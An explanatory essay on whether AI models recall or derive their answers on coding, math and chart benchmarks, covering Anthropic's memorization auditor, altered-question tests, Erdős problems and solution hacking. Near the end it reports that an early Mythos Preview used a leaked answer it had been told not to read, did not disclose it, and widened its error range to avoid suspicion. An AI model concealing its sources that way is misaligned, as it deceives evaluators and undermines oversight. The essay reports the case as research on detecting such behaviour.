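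Suppose one solver in five would choose `get_annotation`, one in 50 would choose `infer_node`, and half would put both in `utils.py`. If these choices are independent, one solver in 500 would match what the tests require by luck. Everyone else would fail, so *a*, the chance of passing without having seen the answer, would be at most 1 in 500. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 500, even without any comparison of the code.

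Those rates are guesses and may be too low. In Ding's audit of SWE-Milestone, units of code that depended on an unstated name or path still passed in about one run in five, although some of those passes may have come from memory. An evaluator would need measured rates from control solvers before relying on a figure like 500. Even so, the comparison with django-14725 shows that "not mentioned in the issue" is too crude a test. The phrase applies to both required names, but a solver could find one of them by joining two words in the issue text.

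### Anthropic's automated auditor

Reading each bug's history by hand takes too long for a benchmark of hundreds of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

The auditor is itself a Claude model. It compares the tested model's patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorized the fix. Its evidence includes code that matches word for word where other solutions were possible, and comments that share distinctive wording. Its instructions are to "discount overlap that any competent solver would produce", which means filtering out the forced and stock elements.

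A separate rule-based check flags any patch whose comments substantially match those in the gold patch. Comments suit a simple check like this because a correct solution never requires particular wording in them, although a solver may copy a comment from code already in the file.

Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and by earlier Claude models. If any attempt by any model looked memorized, Anthropic removed the problem for all models and recalculated their scores on the rest. This rule is hard on Mythos Preview because it also discards problems that only an earlier model may have memorized. Since nobody knows where to set the probability threshold for memorization, Anthropic repeated the calculation across the full range.

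It used 0.7 as its reference threshold and called this setting deliberately sensitive. At that threshold, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models scored 93.9 and 80.8 percent before filtering, so at least 9.6 points of the 13.1-point lead remained.

The share of problems removed does not measure how much the models had memorized. When one suspicious attempt is enough to remove a problem, false alarms add up. Suppose each of three models makes five attempts at every problem, and the auditor wrongly flags 1 percent of attempts at random. The auditor would remove 14 percent of the problems even if no model had memorized anything. In practice, the auditor's errors would tend to fall on the same problems, which would lower that figure, but the 8 to 15 percent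 could still consist largely of false alarms.

One pattern in the results does suggest memorization. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and the suspicious problems returned, the earlier models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems that returned. But the pattern could also arise without memorization, because a correct patch usually looks more like the gold patch than a failed one does. A stronger model will therefore produce more suspicious-looking patches on problems that weaker models can't solve.

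Anthropic also describes a patch that shows both recall and derivation. Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it, then seemed to recall the gold patch, reproducing its helper functions exactly. The exact match is good evidence that the model had memorized the fix, but much weaker evidence that it needed to, since it had already built its own solution. Removing such a problem is reasonable if the aim is a score free of memorized answers, but the model may be able to solve that problem without recall.

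The auditor's main weakness is that Anthropic gives no error rates for it. Two experiments could measure them. In the first, researchers would run the auditor on a model's patches for bugs that were fixed after the model's training ended, where every flag is a false alarm. In the second, they would run it on patches from a model deliberately trained on the gold patches. The auditor should flag most of the patches with distinctive details, and any of these it passes is probably a miss.

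Anthropic also doesn't state whether the auditor receives the issue text. Without it, the auditor couldn't know that Augustin had already written out the fix for django-11451. Using a Claude model as the auditor could also cause errors. If it learned the same fixes in training, it may mistake a familiar solution for an obvious one and discount similarities it should report.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes no change to this method. It refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for its memorization screening. It reports scores of 95 and 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified but gives no filtered scores for the new models.

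### Could the auditor have missed the memorized solutions?

Mythos Preview's lead could survive the filter even if it came entirely from memory, as long as the auditor recognized only some of the memorized patches. A lead like this survives in a simulation that the programmer kmdupr33 published in *anthropic-error*.

The simulation has 500 problems, each with a random suspicion score between 0.05 and 0.9. The model standing in for Opus 4.6 solves about 80 percent of them. The model standing in for Mythos Preview solves the same problems, plus about half of those the first model failed. These extra solutions represent memorized answers, so the second model's lead of about 10 points is due entirely to memory. The simulated auditor raises the suspicion scores of the extra solutions by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, but never above 0.9.

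The simulation then filters each model by its own suspicion scores. This differs from Anthropic's rule, under which a suspicious attempt by one model removes the problem for every model. The difference decides the result. These are the average leads, in percentage points, that the simulation's assumptions imply under each rule:

| Threshold | Each model filtered by its own scores | Problem removed for both models |
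|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

When each model has its own filter, Opus's failures on the problems the other model memorized still count, so the lead barely changes. Anthropic's rule removes those problems for both models, and the lead shrinks to almost nothing as the threshold falls. Anthropic, however, reports a substantial lead at every threshold, apart from some noise when fewer than about 30 problems remain. The published simulation therefore doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result when it uses Anthropic's rule.

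The objection would hold if the auditor were worse. If the simulated auditor had given memorized solutions no higher scores than others, the lead would have stayed at about 10 points under either rule. A steady lead could therefore mean either that Mythos Preview had not memorized the extra solutions or that the auditor couldn't recognize them.

Anthropic's own figures show how many cases the auditor would have had to miss. On SWE-bench Verified, removing 8 to 15 percent of 500 tasks leaves between 425 and 460. A lead of at least 9.6 points on those tasks is worth at least 41 to 44 of them. If memory explained the whole lead, Mythos Preview must have passed that many of the retained tasks from memory without the auditor noticing. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives these figures:

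| Benchmark | Original lead | Smallest lead after filtering | Tasks retained | Missed cases needed | Share of the lead that the auditor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 13.1 points | 9.6 points | 425–460 | 41–44 | 62–67% |
| Pro | 24.4 points | 20.9 points | 621–673 | 130–141 | 73–79% |
| Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 252–273 | 15–16 | 54–58% |

These are minimums, because 3.5 points is the largest amount by which the lead narrowed on any of the three.

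An auditor could miss almost two-thirds of the cases on SWE-bench Verified. Many of the benchmark's tasks are quick fixes with gold patches of only a few lines, and an auditor that follows its instructions should discount most of the content of a memorized patch that short. A model can also remember the idea behind a fix and write its own code, which a comparison of wording would not detect.

But Mythos Preview's lead comes from tasks that Opus 4.6 often fails, and those are more likely to need long patches or names that the issue doesn't give than quick fixes. Long patches and unstated names both leave more room for similarity that the task did not require. For undetected memorization to explain the lead, the auditor would have had to miss it most often on the tasks where it was easiest to detect. This is even harder to believe on SWE-bench Pro, where fixes are generally larger and the auditor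 would have had to miss the memorization behind about three-quarters of the lead.

The objection would require far fewer auditor errors if it claimed that memory accounted for only half of the remaining lead on SWE-bench Verified. The auditor would then have missed 20 to 22 tasks, and the true lead on the filtered tasks would be 4.8 points. Anthropic has published nothing about the auditor's accuracy that rules this out.

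Anthropic also cites internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. Mythos Preview improved on these too, although the discussion of memorization gives no scores. Memorized answers can't explain a gain on problems the model has never seen, so the internal results are good evidence that the model became a better programmer. They can't show how much of its lead on SWE-bench came from that improvement, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

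Anthropic cites similar evidence for Fable 5, which scored 72.9 percent on CursorBench, compared with 64.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor runs this benchmark itself and builds it from its own work and its users' coding tasks. The comparison is between models from different companies, so it supports Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview only indirectly.

Anthropic writes in one place that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement on SWE-bench, and in another that memorization does not explain it. The filtered scores and the internal benchmarks together make a good case for the first, weaker claim. Supporting the stronger claim would require an auditor whose miss rate is known to be low.

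### Answers that leave nothing to compare

When the filter removes all the similarity, the evaluator learns nothing about where the answer came from. A model that recites the fix for django-11451 from memory and a model that copies it from Augustin's issue text submit the same two lines, so the evaluator has no grounds for calling such a task clean.

The problems that pass Anthropic's filter include both tasks of this kind and more informative ones. If a gold patch contains several free choices and the model made different ones, its patch is some evidence against recall, as the misplaced lines were in GPT-5.2's memory test. An evaluator who listed the free choices in advance could report a separate score for the tasks in which recall would be visible. Those tasks would probably be longer and harder than the rest, so their score could not replace the score on the whole benchmark.

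A model can also unintentionally hide similarity that the task did not require. If it reproduces a memorized fix but renames the variables and rewrites the comments to suit the surrounding code, the wording no longer matches. The evaluator then has to compare the method or the location of the change. Independent programmers agree on these more often, so a match is weaker evidence of memorization.

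A short answer, such as an AIME integer or the letter of a multiple-choice option, can't show similarity beyond what the task required. The model's written working may still contain unusual notation or an unnecessary step that matches a published solution. Without the working, an evaluator knows only that the answer is correct, which is very weak evidence that a capable model memorized it.

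## The view that only changed or new problems can settle it

When evaluators can't tell from an answer whether a model remembered it or worked it out, some change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, the answer to the question about seating eight people at a round table falls from 5,040 to 3,600 if two of them refuse to sit together. A model that recites the familiar answer then fails, while one that works the problem out gets 3,600, as any competent solver would.

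Changing the question reverses the likelihood ratio. On the original question, a correct answer favors memorization by a factor of 1/*a*. On the changed question, a model that can only repeat the old answer is right with probability close to 0, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model solved the problem. Its score on such questions also estimates *a* directly, which avoids the circularity. But this works only if the answer changes too. Xiao and Cheng's paraphrased questions kept their original answers, so a model that recognized a question in its new wording could still have recalled the answer.

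Evaluators can alter existing questions, write new ones that match them in style and difficulty, or use questions that first appeared after the model's training ended.

### Altered and matched questions

Two well-known tests of this kind, both from 2024, started from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GSM-Symbolic turned the GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new numbers, while GSM1k used new questions written in the same style and at the same difficulty. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores dropped on GSM1k, and that the GSM-Symbolic team suspected models of matching their training data instead of reasoning. The models in those two studies are now several generations old.

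Newer models lose less accuracy than older ones on altered versions of GSM8K. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps each question's answer with one of the numbers in its text. If a question asks what a baker earns from 12 loaves at $3 each, the reversed version states that the baker earned $36 from 12 loaves and asks for the price of each loaf. A language model rewrites the question, then checks that the new version has exactly one answer and doesn't reveal it.

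Zhao and colleagues had 20 open models answer both versions of each question ten times. On GSM8K, the eight models released in 2023 and 2024 scored 7.2 points lower on the reversed questions, on average. The twelve models from 2025 scored only 0.2 points lower. On AIME, the harder school competition, the same change raised some scores and lowered others. These are the percentages for five of the models, with the original questions first:

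| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.4 → 42.9 | 0.4 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52.1 → 41.4 | 1.4 → 1.1 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4 → 95.6 | 12.1 → 18.2 | 4.6 → 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 95.0 → 96.1 | 25.0 → 26.8 | 16.4 → 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 → 96.5 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |

Memorizing the original answers can't explain the rises. Zhao and colleagues attribute them partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. The reversed questions may also be easier to guess, because each asks for a number that appeared in the original problem, and such numbers are often small.

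O'Brien and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic. In their tests, a plus sign may mean multiplication, or every result may be 5 higher than usual, and the model has to infer the rule from examples. GPT-5 got 87.7 percent right with 512 examples. With no examples, it got 19.8 percent right, because about a fifth of the ordinary answers happened to remain correct. For instance, 2 + 2 is still 4 when the plus sign means multiplication. An evaluator who overlooked these coincidences would give a model credit for a fifth of the test when it had only done ordinary arithmetic.

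### The CharXiv remix

Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a chart benchmark, in the training data. To judge Mythos Preview's score, it altered 100 questions or their images by hand, aiming to change the answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. A new version might ask for a different label on the same chart, or for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest.

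Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

The result is good evidence against a large effect. A model that recalled 30 percent of the original answers and solved 80 percent of the remaining questions would score 86 percent on the originals but only 80 percent on altered questions of equal difficulty. But all three models scored higher on the altered questions, which suggests that those questions were slightly easier. If the hypothetical model could solve 87 percent of them, its score would rise despite the recall. With only 100 questions, a score in the mid-80s also has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

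The method also doesn't suit every benchmark, and Anthropic could not use it to rescue its MMMU-Pro score.

### Why a drop in scores is ambiguous

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a 100-question test and 80 percent on an altered version. Memorization could produce that gap, and so could harder questions:

| | Half the answers memorized | Nothing memorized, altered questions harder |
|---|---|---|
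| Original questions recalled | 50 | 0 |
| Original questions solved | 40 of the other 50 | 90 |
| Original score | 90% | 90% |
| Altered questions solved | 80 | 80 |
| Altered score | 80% | 80% |
| Expected result for a control solver | Same score on both tests | Lower score on the altered test |

The model's own scores are identical in the two columns. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs control solvers.

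Another option is to make the same alteration to an exam that the model can't have seen. Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this kind. DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME, so they may have seen the 2024 exam in training but can't have seen the 2025 one. The two larger R1 models in the study lost 14.3 and 19.3 points on the reversed 2024 exam, and 7.8 and 12.9 points on the reversed 2025 exam. Reversal alone can therefore lower a capable model's score by many points. If it had the same effect in both years, memorization would explain only about 6.5 points of each model's loss on the 2024 exam. With about 30 problems per exam, even that difference could be due to chance.

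On the altered arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B got 51.3 percent right when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples, but 81.7 percent when the prompt stated the rule. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding the rule, so an evaluator who blamed every wrong answer on memorized arithmetic would have been mistaken.

Average scores also don't show which answers a model recalled. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.0 percent on both versions of MATH-500, yet Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen models solved some questions only in their original form and others only in their reversed form. Recall is most likely among the questions solved only in their original form, but some questions fall into that group by chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving any question, it will solve the original and fail the altered version in 16 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) without having memorized anything. Zhao and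 colleagues reduced this noise by using the majority result of the ten attempts.

They also found that models from the same family tended to fail the same reversed questions after solving the originals. They argue that difficulty alone can't fully explain this, since models from every family should fail hard questions. Either shared training data or shared gaps in skill would explain it. Some models gave the original answer to the reversed question, which is more direct evidence of memorization.

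### Problems newer than the model

Problems from a contest held after a model's training ends can be used unchanged. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which sets six proof problems for high school students, took place on March 21 and 22, after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data for Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6 percent, averaged over ten attempts at each problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 percent, and Anthropic lists published scores of 95.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 74.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

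Anthropic followed the grading method of MathArena, which publishes model scores on mathematics contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic's own models, but Gemini found nothing wrong with 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 proofs. MathArena had given Opus 4.6 47.0 percent, so Anthropic's grading seems to have been slightly stricter.

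One objection is that new contest problems may resemble old ones. Close resemblances can go unnoticed for years. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a supposedly open research problem that turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

To explain Mythos Preview's score, though, the resemblance to old problems would have to extend to nearly the whole exam. Without any three of the six problems, the model would still average at least 95 percent on the rest. Opus 4.6 had presumably learned from many of the same old contests, but it scored less than half as much. And applying a known technique to a new problem is derivation, which the contest is meant to test.

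A high score on a new contest shows that a model can solve such problems, but not that it derived its answers to older ones. The contest is also not a reliable test of later models, which may have trained on its problems and solutions.

Unpublished problems avoid some of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project whose contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never posted online. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems. For seven of the problems, expert referees passed at least one of the AI solutions.

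### Open problems as the limiting case

A model can't recall an answer that nobody has written. Adamczewski and Bloom built their own benchmark on this principle, using 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, so the evaluators don't need an answer key.

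Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. It disproved one conjecture six times, using what appear to be three distinct arguments, and that variety is further evidence that it was not reciting a memorized proof.

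As people and models resolve these conjectures, the proofs will enter training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture resolved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. They also warn that a solution may mostly rearrange known ideas, so success doesn't show how original the model was.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n* and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. The model's arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1 + *δ*</sup> pairs for some fixed *δ* greater than 0.

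Most mathematicians had believed Erdős, so a model that recited the prevailing opinion would have been wrong, just as it would be on an altered question.

Erdős's arrangement is a square grid, and it works because some circles pass through many grid points. A circle centered on a grid point with a squared radius of 5 passes through 8 others. With a squared radius of 5 × 13 the number is 16, and with 5 × 13 × 17 it is 32. Each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number. Every point well inside a large grid therefore has many others at the same distance, and rescaling the grid makes that distance one unit.

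In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains how the new construction differs. Both constructions use number systems in which ordinary primes split into further factors. Let *D* be the degree of the system, which is roughly its number of dimensions, and let the construction multiply *t* primes of about size *T*. Then, as a rough guide:

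number of points: *n* ≈ *T*<sup>*Dt*/2</sup>

number of pairs ≈ *n* × 2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> = *n*<sup>1 + log 2/log *T*</sup>

Erdős kept the degree fixed, so he needed more, and therefore larger, primes as *n* grew, and the gain in the exponent, log 2/log *T*, shrank toward zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and raised the degree instead, so *T* stayed the same and the gain never disappeared.

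The tools for doing this already existed. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the main ideas to earlier work in number theory, including a method from the 1960s for building suitable systems of unlimited degree. They identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. One of them, Will Sawin, explains that people had missed it because every choice of system with a fixed degree gives essentially Erdős's original result, so nothing suggested that a sequence of larger systems would help.

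The nine mathematicians differ in how much credit they give the model. Arul Shankar writes of "original ingenious ideas," while Timothy Gowers suspects that a fairly short series of hints would have led an expert to the same proof. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the group could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had asked them to look for one. An evaluator who asks only whether the model recalled the answer can accept all three judgments about originality, because combining known tools into a proof that nobody had written is derivation.

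Wood also objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related earlier work. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarizes the model's reasoning rather than reproducing it, so readers can check only to a limited extent which papers the model drew on.

### Solutions that turned out to be in print

The argument from open problems fails if someone has already published a solution. Thomas Bloom's website, the usual list of Erdős problems, may list a problem as open simply because nobody has found a published solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

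Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, found the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open. The agent's own checking step kept 212 answers, and human mathematicians could classify 200 of these as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the correct answers addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. That left 13:

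| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia identified a solution in the literature | 5 |
| Aletheia gave its own solution, and people later found an earlier one | 3 |
| Aletheia solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution found | 3 |
| Aletheia solved the whole problem, with no earlier solution found | 2 |

Eight of the 13 therefore had earlier solutions. The team had once counted nine results as apparently new, but reduced that to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining five before but hadn't considered them important enough to publish.

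For the three problems in the second row, the team checked the agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the earlier source. But the model could still have absorbed the solution in training, which the logs wouldn't show. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism," in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution.

Their most likely example is Erdős problem 1089, about how many points can fit in a high-dimensional space with only a few different distances between them. With two distances in 100 dimensions, Aletheia's argument shows that the largest possible set has between 5,050 and 5,151 points. The upper limit comes from a 1983 paper, which Aletheia cited, and the lower limit from a short construction. As the number of dimensions grows, the ratio between the limits approaches 1, which settles Erdős's question.

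The team's experts later found the answer in a passing remark in a 1981 paper by two of the 1983 paper's three authors. Aletheia's reasoning never mentions the 1981 paper, but it mentions the 1983 paper many times, and Feng and colleagues consider unconscious plagiarism very likely. They may underrate convergence, because a solver who starts from the 1983 limit needs only a construction that comes close to it, and everyone who succeeds gets the same final value. The published proof can't show whether the agent remembered the remark or found the construction itself.

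Problem 397, which resembles the Chinese contest question, is just as hard to classify. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same simple counterexample as Aletheia. Two solvers might well find the same simple counterexample independently, but both models may have learned from a common source, such as a discussion of the contest question.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An obscure problem is a poor test of whether a model derived its answer, because few people have looked for an existing solution. Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems that they judged difficult and important, most of which mathematicians have studied closely for decades. These problems are much less likely to have an overlooked solution, as was true of the unit distance problem, but models are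 also much less likely to solve them. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored zero.

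## The view that recall and derivation cannot be cleanly separated

Even the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture relied on number theory it had learned. Every derivation depends on remembered material, so it may be a mistake to ask whether a model recalled an answer or derived it.

Four students could each find that eight people can sit around a table in 5,040 ways. The first has seen the question before and remembers the number. The second remembers the formula for *n* people, (*n* − 1)!, and puts in 8. The third remembers only that rotating everyone leaves the order unchanged, and so divides the 40,320 ways of filling eight chairs by 8. The fourth works out that three people can sit in 2 ways and four people in 6, and extends the pattern. All four used something they had learned, though some of their memories are much more specific than others. Anyone who calls one student's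 answer recall and the next one's derivation has to choose how specific a memory must be to count as recall.

### Degrees of memorization

Nwadike and colleagues divide the ways of reaching a correct answer into three:

- **Memorization** reproduces a text that the model has seen, almost token for token. It usually fails if the wording changes much.
- **Comprehension** relies on learned associations and survives a paraphrase. One multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer it.
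- **Reasoning** searches for a chain of steps from the question to the answer. The solver chooses each step in light of the one before and stops when the chain is complete.

The categories overlap. Nwadike and colleagues treat memorization as an extreme case of comprehension, and comprehension as something that reasoning needs.

The same problem can also fall into different categories for different models. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three grade-school word problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. No clear number of examples separates the two cases. Training Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR stories raised its score on both halves, possibly because it had learned to complete a familiar pattern.

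The definitions don't tell an evaluator which answers deserve credit. The student who put 8 into a formula did no searching, so by this standard the answer involved no reasoning, but most mathematics teachers would still give it full marks.

### When either route would have worked

On the SWE-bench task, Claude Mythos Preview built its own fix and then seemed to recall the gold patch, so the result is hard to place in a single category. If its first fix would have passed the hidden tests, recall changed only the form of the answer, and the model deserves credit for solving the problem.

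An evaluator could check whether the model had fixed the bug before the apparent recall by saving the code from that point and running the hidden tests on it. The evaluator would need to examine any failure more closely, because a version that fixed the bug could still fail if the tests required a name that appears only in the gold patch.

Cases in which either recall or derivation would have worked may be common. The model described earlier scores 97 percent because it has memorized 70 of 100 answers and can solve 90 percent of the other 30 problems. If the memorized problems are no harder than the others, it could also have solved 63 of those 70, so either route would have been enough for 63 of its 97 correct answers.

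An evaluator who marks all 70 memorized answers wrong will score this model at 27 percent. Dropping those problems leaves 27 correct answers out of 30, or 90 percent, which is the model's actual ability. Anthropic dropped suspicious problems from SWE-bench, but its rule of marking looked-up answers wrong on Humanity's Last Exam can understate a model's ability.

### Guess and check

A model can also guess an answer and check that it fits. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this "solution hacking" when the guess replaces the step the problem was meant to test. They judge a technique by its role in the solution. Testing possible roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the solver covers every possibility. Remembering a likely answer and checking it against one condition is not legitimate, because other answers may satisfy that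 condition.

A panel of AI judges looked for hacks in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models. The share of correct answers it flagged ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate rose from 2.2 percent on easy problems to 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Weaker models account for part of that rise. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates were 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 percent.

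Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39 percent of the solutions that human experts had labeled as hacks. But it also flagged 17 percent of the solutions the experts considered clean. At those error rates, the panel overcounts hacks when their true rate is below about 30 percent, because false alarms then outnumber misses. Ten of the eleven models had fewer than 30 percent of their correct answers flagged, so their figures could well be too high. The error rates probably vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged almost nothing on the easy problems.

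Some of the judgments are also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the check shows only that the candidates match the given product. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is correct. Many mathematicians would probably start with the sixth root too.

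In physics, 66 percent of the hacks involved guessing a formula, often from memory, and in chemistry, 60 percent involved guessing the answer itself. A chemist might recognize a likely compound from a few clues and then confirm the guess. This uses both recall and reasoning, and a thorough check can make the result as reliable as a derivation.

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, and the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. Flagged answers accounted for 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost, and unflagged answers for the other 3.4. On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9 to 56.2 percent. The models had evidently been guessing some answers they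 could derive.

### What the working can show

A model's written working may not settle how it reached an answer, but Anthropic relied on it to estimate memorization on BrowseComp. Mythos Preview scored 24.0 percent without the web, but 15.1 percent on short responses alone. Anthropic preferred the lower figure as a limit on memorization because some responses longer than 5,000 tokens showed genuine deduction.

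Length is a poor guide to whether a model recalled or derived an answer. A response of 5,000 tokens can be several thousand words long, which leaves plenty of room for deduction, so some of the 15.1 percent may not be memorized. A long response can also begin with a recalled answer and spend the rest checking it.

The second error could be large. If half of the responses were short, they would account for only about 7.6 of the 24.0 points, and recall could have contributed to any of the remaining 16.4. The only firm upper limit on recall in this test is the full 24.0 percent, which assumes the model recalled every correct answer. Even that may be too low for the ordinary test, because a model might recall more when it has time to think.

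A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors, and found that the answer could stay the same. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model used. They suggest testing this by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

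In the round-table problem, an evaluator could replace 7! with 6! in the model's working. A model that relies on the working should then answer 720. One that still answers 5,040 may have memorized that number, or it may have corrected the error. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model relied on the working, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it didn't.

A model sometimes settles on its answer well before it finishes writing out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with their internal activity. They trained probes, simple programs that predict a model's final answer from that activity. On easy questions that mostly test knowledge, the probes could identify the answer long before another AI model could identify it from the text. Stopping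 the models once the probes were confident cut token use by up to 80 percent, with similar accuracy. On difficult graduate-level science questions, it cut token use by at most 30 percent.

A model may reach an answer early because it memorized the answer or because the problem is easy. To help tell these apart, evaluators could compare problems it may have seen in training with new ones of the same difficulty. If the answer appeared much earlier on the problems it may have seen, memory would be the likely reason. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the expected answer. A change of course in a model's written reasoning therefore probably reflects a real change inside the model.

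When a model writes no steps, recall can look just like silent calculation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solve grade-school mathematics problems in several languages this way. To separate the two explanations, the study changes the meaning of each question, as in the tests of changed problems, and also paraphrases it. A model that derives the answer should still solve the paraphrased question, but one that remembers only the original wording may fail.

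### Looking inside the model

Researchers have found some internal differences between recall and reasoning. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2025 paper by Hong and colleagues, argues that one direction in this space controls the balance between the two. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones. But an evaluator already knows that an AIME problem calls for reasoning. It is harder to tell whether a model recalled its answer to that problem, and a method that sorts questions by type may not be able to do so.

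*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether recall and reasoning use separate parts of a model. If they do, disabling the parts used for recall should harm factual answers and leave reasoning intact, and disabling the parts used for reasoning should do the opposite.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives a reason to expect some overlap between recall and derivation. The researchers trained models on arithmetic and on questions that combine two facts, and included some wrong answers in the training data. A model could memorize the false sum 42 + 58 = 137 and still add 87 and 19 correctly. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to reuse existing structures, so that memorized exceptions build on the mechanisms for reasoning. If larger models work the same way, activity in those mechanisms won't show that a model derived its answer.

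Internal evidence can still show that a particular answer was copied. Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight."

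Anthropic examined the model's features, patterns of internal activity that researchers have linked to particular concepts. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features linked to cheating and privileged information became strongly active. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final model.

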